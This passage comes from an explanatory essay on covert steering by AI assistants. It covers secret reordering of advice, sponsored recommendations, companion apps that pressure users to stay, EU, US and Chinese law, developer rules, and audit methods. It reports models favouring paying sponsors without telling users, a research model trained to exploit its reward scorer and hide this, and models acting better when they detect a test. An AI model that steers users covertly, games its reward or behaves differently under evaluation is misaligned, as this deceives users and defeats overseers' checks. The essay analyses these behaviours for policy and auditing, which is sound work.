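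Or the assistant could quietly put the seven-hour timetable first and make the others look muddled. The student would pick the first one and never learn that the assistant disagreed.

Quiet reordering might do the most good. Suppose the assistant is right about 90 of 100 such students, while the other 10 have good reasons it doesn't know about, such as a long nap every afternoon. Reordering changes the plans of 30% of both groups, so it helps 27 students and harms 3, a net benefit of 24. The open objection persuades 20% of the 90 but only 5% of the 10, because they can explain their reasons. It helps 18 students and harms 0.5 on average, a net benefit of 17.5.

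If the assistant is right about only 60 of the students, the net benefits are 6 for reordering and 10 for the open objection. The two are equal when it is right about roughly 71. On these invented numbers, secrecy is better only if the assistant is usually right and being open makes it considerably less persuasive. If being open didn't make it less persuasive to the first group, so that the objection also persuaded 30% of them, the objection would be better unless the assistant was never wrong.

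The evidence suggests that disclosure often makes persuasion only slightly less effective. Debunking still worked when people knew its purpose, and labels on sponsored books reduced the chatbot's influence only a little. The effect can be larger when disclosure gives people a reason for doubt. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who had been warned of an AI's political bias found it less persuasive and trusted AI chatbots somewhat less. The persuader lost influence because those people were using relevant information, which is the reason to disclose it.

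The calculation also depends on the assistant trying to help. A company that sold sleep supplements could produce the same reordered list, and the student could not tell the difference. If people accept hidden steering because it is usually well meant, they lose a simple reason to object when it isn't.

### When openness doesn't settle it

Much of this disagreement goes away if the assistant says what it favours and why. Sunstein wants people to remain free to refuse, and Forethought would forbid influence that the AI doesn't disclose. But an assistant that openly backed one side of a referendum would still be talking to millions of people at once, and, as Cosmos Institute points out, people can rely too heavily even on transparent advice.

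The hardest case is a person who tells an assistant that they intend to kill themselves. A suicidal crisis can meet all three conditions for justified paternalism that Sunstein and Thaler cite from the political theorist Dennis Thompson: the person's judgment is impaired, the intervention is temporary and reversible, and it prevents a serious and irreversible harm.

Most of a good response can still be open. The assistant can say that it won't help with the plan, and urge the person to call a crisis line or someone they trust. But it might also slow the conversation down, choose gentler words and mention the crisis line before addressing anything else the person asked about, without explaining these choices. Explaining them at that moment could do harm, and many people would probably be glad of the choices afterwards.

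This exception needs narrow limits. An assistant sees only the conversation, so it could mistake a novelist's research for a plan. A company could also count any unhappy user who wants to log off as being in crisis, and companion apps already pressure people to stay. The permission should therefore end when the danger does, and the assistant should still answer honestly if the person asks what it is doing.

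The student with the timetable doesn't meet Thompson's conditions. Sleeping four hours a night is unwise, but the student can understand the objection and change the plan after a bad week.

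## What do laws, company rules and safeguards do about covert steering?

Most laws written for AI systems deal with chatbots that pass for people or with manipulation that does someone serious harm. An assistant that admits to being an AI and quietly favours a sponsor usually does neither, so these laws mostly don't cover it. Older consumer law works better, but only when the user is buying something. AI companies have stricter written rules, but outsiders can't easily check whether their models follow them.

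### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) protects everyone, while Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation. A company that breaks either rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, left both manipulation bans unchanged. It postponed some other duties and added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

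An AI system breaks Article 5(1)(a) if it meets all three conditions: it uses a banned technique, the technique distorts someone's behaviour, and the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets each condition, but the courts' interpretation prevails.

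The banned techniques are subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. Subliminal techniques, such as images flashed too quickly to notice, work outside a person's awareness. Manipulative ones typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. The Commission doesn't read "purposefully" as requiring intent, so a system can break the rule by using a technique it learned from its training data or from human feedback, even if nobody intended it to. That would cover the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings. A company has a defence if the behaviour was incidental and the company had taken appropriate precautions.

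The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. Regulators normally consider the effect on an average member of the affected group, but they can consider a single person if the manipulation is highly personalised. They can act before anyone's decision is distorted if that is likely enough to happen. A randomized experiment can show that steering changed people's choices, but not whether it did so by impairing their judgment or by giving them a good argument.

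The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is lasting or reversible. But the effect on each individual must also be significant. This requirement excludes most everyday steering. The Commission also says regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

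Because of the harm requirement, covert steering meant to help people can also be lawful. One of the Commission's examples of a lawful system is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. An assistant that secretly rearranged a student's timetables to get them more sleep would presumably be lawful too.

#### People with less protection against manipulation

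Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit one of the listed vulnerabilities and distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or probably will cause, significant harm. One example is an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor neighbourhoods. The article doesn't require proof that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

Loneliness isn't on the list, because the Commission considers it something anyone may experience. A companion app that exploits lonely adults would therefore have to break the general ban. The Commission suggests an app could do so by making users so emotionally dependent that they risk serious harm, such as suicidal behaviour. An app that is merely warm and engaging is lawful. The hook that kept people talking to Jessie for another minute and a half would be hard to prosecute under either rule, unless someone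 could show that months of such hooks harm users.

### Is the sponsored dishwasher legal?

The dishwasher assistant shows how much the legal result depends on the harm element. In all three versions, a sponsor pays the operator and the user doesn't know about the payment. The table applies the AI Act and the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 consumer law, to each version. No court has ruled on these examples, so the entries are open to dispute.

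| What the assistant does | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | EU consumer law |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a shortage | Deceptive and likely to distort the choice, but little harm | Unlawful: a false claim about availability |
| Lists true advantages and omits the noise | Possibly deceptive, but little harm | Unlawful if the omission would change an average buyer's decision |
| Argues honestly but hides the sponsor | Probably no banned technique, and little harm | Probably unlawful: hidden payment |

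The assistant probably doesn't break the AI Act in any of these versions, because ending up with a slightly worse dishwasher isn't a significant harm. It probably would break the Act if it used the same lies to sell a fraudulent investment to someone with modest savings.

Consumer law has no such threshold. A misleading practice only has to be likely to change an average consumer's decision, and the EU's highest court has held that even accurate information can mislead through its presentation. A 2019 amendment also bans traders from selling higher places in search results without telling consumers. A chatbot's recommendation may or may not count as a search result, but hiding its commercial purpose can be a misleading omission either way.

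The honest advocate is hard to classify under the AI Act. The Commission describes persuasion as transparent, including about the system's objectives, and this assistant hides one of them. But influence that doesn't meet this description isn't automatically a banned technique. The law therefore has the same gap as the definition from Akbulut and colleagues, in which sound reasons without a transparent goal fit neither category.

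#### Who would enforce it?

The Digital Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office the sole enforcer for most systems in which one company supplies both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The same applies to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If the dishwasher shop built its assistant on another company's model, a national regulator would normally be responsible. The Commission would still expect the model's developer to build in reasonable safeguards and forbid banned uses in its contracts.

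Anyone who suspects a violation can complain. This helps against a chatbot that threatens or insults people, but much less against steering that most users don't notice. Regulators can also investigate on their own initiative and demand documents, which will matter more for covert steering.

### The code for the most advanced models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to describing covert steering. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet some of their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

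Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory to the chapter must examine, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The definition covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, particularly in long conversations or when people can't reasonably detect the influence. A developer can't dismiss the risk just because no individual has suffered provable harm.

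But the chapter covers risks to large populations and important decision-makers, so one shop's sponsored assistant is too small to fall within its scope. It also requires developers to assess and reduce a risk, but doesn't forbid them to steer anyone. A developer could assess the risk carefully, conclude that what remained was acceptable, and release the model.

The testing rules are fairly demanding. Developers must evaluate a model before release. They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the new model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable. The outside evaluators should get the system prompt and, where appropriate, a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. The chapter suggests that 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. That would be enough time to test the effects of short conversations, but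 not the effects of conversations over a year.

Monitoring AI systems after release could help address covert steering. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that signatories met on 17 July 2026 to discuss how information about real-world use could support risk assessments. The discussion imposed no new duty on them.

### Laws on companion chatbots

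California's law on companion chatbots also requires less than its stated purpose suggests. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, describes that purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks". But the law mainly requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it is human, and to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must take extra steps when they know a user is a minor. An early version would also have required operators to take steps against rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people gambling, but legislators removed this requirement.

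The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) that October, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. From July 2027, operators must also report each year on how they respond to suicidal users. People injured because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). In July 2026, a bill to amend the law was before a State Assembly committee, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*.

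The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the definition of a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A general-purpose assistant with a memory might qualify, but a shopping assistant probably wouldn't, because customer-service bots are exempt, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

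New York passed its law earlier in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes the law's transparency and safety provisions as similar to California's. Companion chatbots in New York must remind users that they aren't talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues.

These reminders may help people who are confused about what they are talking to, but such confusion isn't the main problem with attachment. The users who mourned GPT-4o knew it was an AI. A companion could give every required reminder and still beg its user not to leave, or recommend a restaurant without disclosing that the restaurant had paid. Users who already know that a companion is artificial would learn more from being told who pays for its recommendations.

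#### The federal inquiry

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots. They included OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI. The FTC asked how the companies measured harm to children and teenagers and how they made money from users' engagement. The second question is more relevant to steering, because a company's internal records may show whether it knew that a feature made users dependent. The orders were part of a study, and the FTC didn't accuse the companies of breaking the law.

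The FTC can already act against hidden sponsorship because federal law bans deceptive business practices, including omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. As in Europe, the dishwasher shop is probably at greater legal risk from this old rule than from laws about chatbots.

#### China's more direct approach

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI interaction that address manipulation more directly. They would forbid providers from manipulating users' emotions or tricking them into unreasonable decisions. Providers also couldn't design services with the goal of replacing users' social lives, controlling their psychology or making them addicted. The service would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a person would have to take over the conversation if a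 user spoke of suicide.

These Chinese rules would cover a companion chatbot that pleads with users, which California's law does not, though terms like "emotional manipulation" give regulators wide discretion. The rules also restrict companies but not the state. The Chinese government requires generative AI services to uphold its "core socialist values", so its rules protect users much better from commercial steering than from political steering.

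### What companies tell their own models

The big developers' written rules are stricter than the law. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to think and behave. It says Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses, pursue hidden agendas or create false impressions through selective emphasis. It treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or expects that they would be upset to find out.

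One reason Anthropic gives for this is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. In the constitution, Anthropic therefore asks Claude to protect people's ability to reason for themselves and to encourage only reliance that they would endorse on reflection.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. The 2025 versions prohibited the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. They counted psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering, on the grounds that people should be free to seek the truth for themselves.

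#### Are operators bound?

The wording "an agenda of its own" leaves open whether an AI may pursue someone else's agenda. The dishwasher assistant tries to sell Brand A only because the operator prompted it to. Whether it may do so depends on how much power the developer gives operators.

Under Claude's constitution, operators may restrict what Claude does but may not turn it against its users. Claude should refuse to create false urgency against a user's interests, for example by inventing a shortage, even if the operator tells it to. Giving a selective list of options conflicts with its standards of honesty. It is less clear whether Claude may make an honest argument for a sponsor's product without disclosing the sponsorship. Claude may keep a system prompt confidential and should generally follow an instruction that has a plausible business reason, but secretly promoting a sponsor looks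 a lot like a hidden agenda.

Developers also bind operators by contract. OpenAI's usage policies, for example, forbid customers from using its services to manipulate or deceive people. A developer can close the account of an operator that breaks the rules, but it has to detect the violation first, and it would lose a paying customer by doing so.

Rules like these don't guarantee that a model will follow them. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 promoted sponsored books when instructed to, and most of the models in the flight experiment favoured the sponsor. Promoting a book that is as good as any other may not break a developer's rules, but recommending a flight that costs twice as much is harder to defend.

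### Should persuasion have a danger threshold?

Large developers also have frameworks for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In 2025, two of these developers made opposite decisions about persuasion.

In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. The new version covers only severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and persuasion didn't fit its criteria. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including the Model Spec, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

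In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the framework's threshold for this risk if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and could reasonably be expected to cause severe, large-scale harm by doing so. DeepMind saw this as a form of misuse that its research had made it possible to evaluate. In their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues explain and extend the tests behind the results DeepMind published with Gemini 3 Pro.

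OpenAI reasonably argues that the danger of persuasion depends heavily on how someone uses it. DeepMind's experiments support this, since the same model had different effects in finance and health, and in India and the UK. A single persuasiveness score would be a poor guide to a model's effects in a particular field or country. But restrictions on political campaigning apply after release, and investigators can only act on misuse they find. A threshold gives a company a reason to test before release and to delay a model that fails, so DeepMind's choice seems better, provided the company treats the test results as rough.

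The practical difference in Europe may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI has signed the EU code and so has to assess harmful manipulation anyway. Both companies' frameworks are reserved for severe harm, so they aren't meant to cover an assistant whose steering costs each user a few euros.

### How could anyone check?

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen lists five ways to test a system's influence, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Researchers can check whether the model refuses requests to manipulate, let it talk to simulated users, or have experts try to make it misbehave. They can also study real users' conversations after release or run randomized trials with people. Companies and researchers mostly use the two cheapest methods.

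Developers can test whether a model attempts manipulation by running thousands of conversations with simulated users overnight and counting false claims or appeals to fear. These tests are poor evidence of whether the attempts would work, because that depends on who the user is and what they already believe. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, and that a simulation's value depends on how well it imitates people. They still think developers should measure attempts, which can be observed before anyone uses the product.

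Trials with people can provide good evidence that an AI system distorts behaviour. Evidence of significant harm, which also matters for the law, has to come from elsewhere, because researchers can't ethically cause participants serious harm. That is why Akbulut and colleagues measured small effects on beliefs, petitions and donations.

Reading published system prompts is an easier way to check for covert steering, as long as the published prompt is the one in use. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI has promised to do the same for Grok. But businesses that build on these models rarely publish theirs, and reading a prompt can't reveal a bias that comes from training.

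#### Auditing a model for a hidden aim

Auditors have to examine the model itself to find biases that come from training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether this could work. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Then they asked four teams that didn't know the model's aim to find it.

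Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found its hidden aim. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The test involved one fairly elaborate hidden aim in one model, so the success rate is weak evidence about audits in general. But the result fits the finding that auditors who see only a model's answers can miss a narrow secret loyalty, and it suggests that a regulator with the same access as an ordinary customer would miss a lot.

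#### Changing something that shouldn't matter

Auditors can also change a fact that has nothing to do with the user's needs and see whether the advice changes. They can do this without understanding how the model works or deciding which dishwasher is best.

Suppose an auditor takes some typical requests for a dishwasher and runs the assistant 200 times. In half of the runs, the system prompt includes the line about Brand A's payment and the instruction to favour it. In the other half, the auditor removes both. The products, prices and requests stay the same. In this invented example, the assistant recommends Brand A in 70% of the sponsored runs and 30% of the others, so the effect of sponsorship is

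70% − 30% = 40 percentage points

Allowing for chance variation with 100 runs of each kind, the effect is roughly 27 to 53 points, so it is clearly real. This is the same comparison Qiu and Mei made, but it measures what the assistant recommends instead of what the user buys.

The unsponsored runs are the control group. The 30% rate for Brand A in those runs isn't evidence of bias, because Brand A may be the best choice for that many people.

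Detecting smaller effects takes more runs. The auditor would need about 8,400 runs of each kind to reliably detect a rise from 30% to 32%. That would be expensive with human participants but cheap with software. The auditor should also count how many of the sponsored recommendations mention the payment. If they all do, the assistant is still steering people, but not covertly.

The same method works for other interests. An auditor could change which investment the chief executive prefers, or who owns the company that built the model. This method is harder to use when the bias comes from training, because there is no line to remove. The auditor can instead swap the brand names on two otherwise identical product descriptions. If the recommendation follows the name, the model favours the brand, though that preference may be justified, for example by the brand's record of reliability. Using invented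 brands avoids that problem but can't reveal a bias toward a real brand.

Outsiders also can't edit a shop's system prompt. If they know when a sponsorship deal began, they can compare the assistant's answers before and after that date, but prices and products may have changed too. A regulator could require the shop to run the test and keep the results.

A model might also behave better when it recognises a test. The European Commission gives this as an example of a deceptive technique that Article 5 may prohibit, but the ban doesn't help an auditor who has been fooled. Using real customers' requests, with their permission, would make the test harder to recognise.

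### What still gets through

Suppose an assistant steers a million people to a sponsored dishwasher that costs €40 more than an equally good one. Together they lose €40 million, but none suffers significant harm, so the AI Act's ban doesn't apply. Consumer law can deal with this case because they bought a product, but it can't do much about an assistant that moves a million people slightly toward one side of a referendum. The EU requires labels on political advertising, but a slanted answer may not count as an advertisement, especially if nobody paid for it.

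Legislators could write a ban that doesn't depend on harm to each person. The Digital Omnibus does this for intimate images. A company breaks the rule if its system could foreseeably produce them and lacks adequate safeguards. A ban on concealing who pays for a recommendation could work similarly and would be much easier to enforce than a ban on harmful manipulation. A rule for political opinions would be harder to write because someone would have to decide which answers are slanted.

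Gradual influence is difficult to prove even when the harm is serious. The European Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly, and regulators don't have to show exactly when it will occur, but they do need a plausible link between the technique and the harm. A person who has become isolated after a year with a companion app may also have lost a job or a partner, and nobody knows how that year would have gone without the app. Companies could produce much better evidence by withholding a feature from a randomly chosen group of users and comparing them with other users after a year. Most companies already run shorter experiments of this kind to find out what keeps people using a product.

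Covert steering is hardest to regulate when an AI system is honest but doesn't disclose its leanings. The agent that advised Anthropic's analysts told the truth and defended reasonable choices, so a regulator would have found no false claim. No sponsor had paid for its advice either. Developers can't remove every leaning, but they could measure leanings by running a model many times on questions with several good answers, and publish the results. A warning that the model "may have preferences" would be useless, but telling a user that the agent recommends crops per hectare in nine runs out of ten would help, because the user could then ask for arguments for the alternative.

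Open models create a different problem because anyone can download and change them. The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but not systems that break Article 5, so a business can't escape the ban by using an open model, though a fraudster using a false name can avoid enforcement, at least until someone finds them. Zhan and colleagues needed only a new system prompt to turn open models into chatbots that collected personal information. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

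Someone who runs an open model on their own computer may have no operator. That protects them from a shop's secret instructions, but the model's developer, or a stranger who retrained it and put it online, could still have built covert steering into the weights. No company is watching for complaints or able to close an account. If an auditor later finds a hidden loyalty in the model, the publisher can take the model down, but copies already downloaded will keep working.
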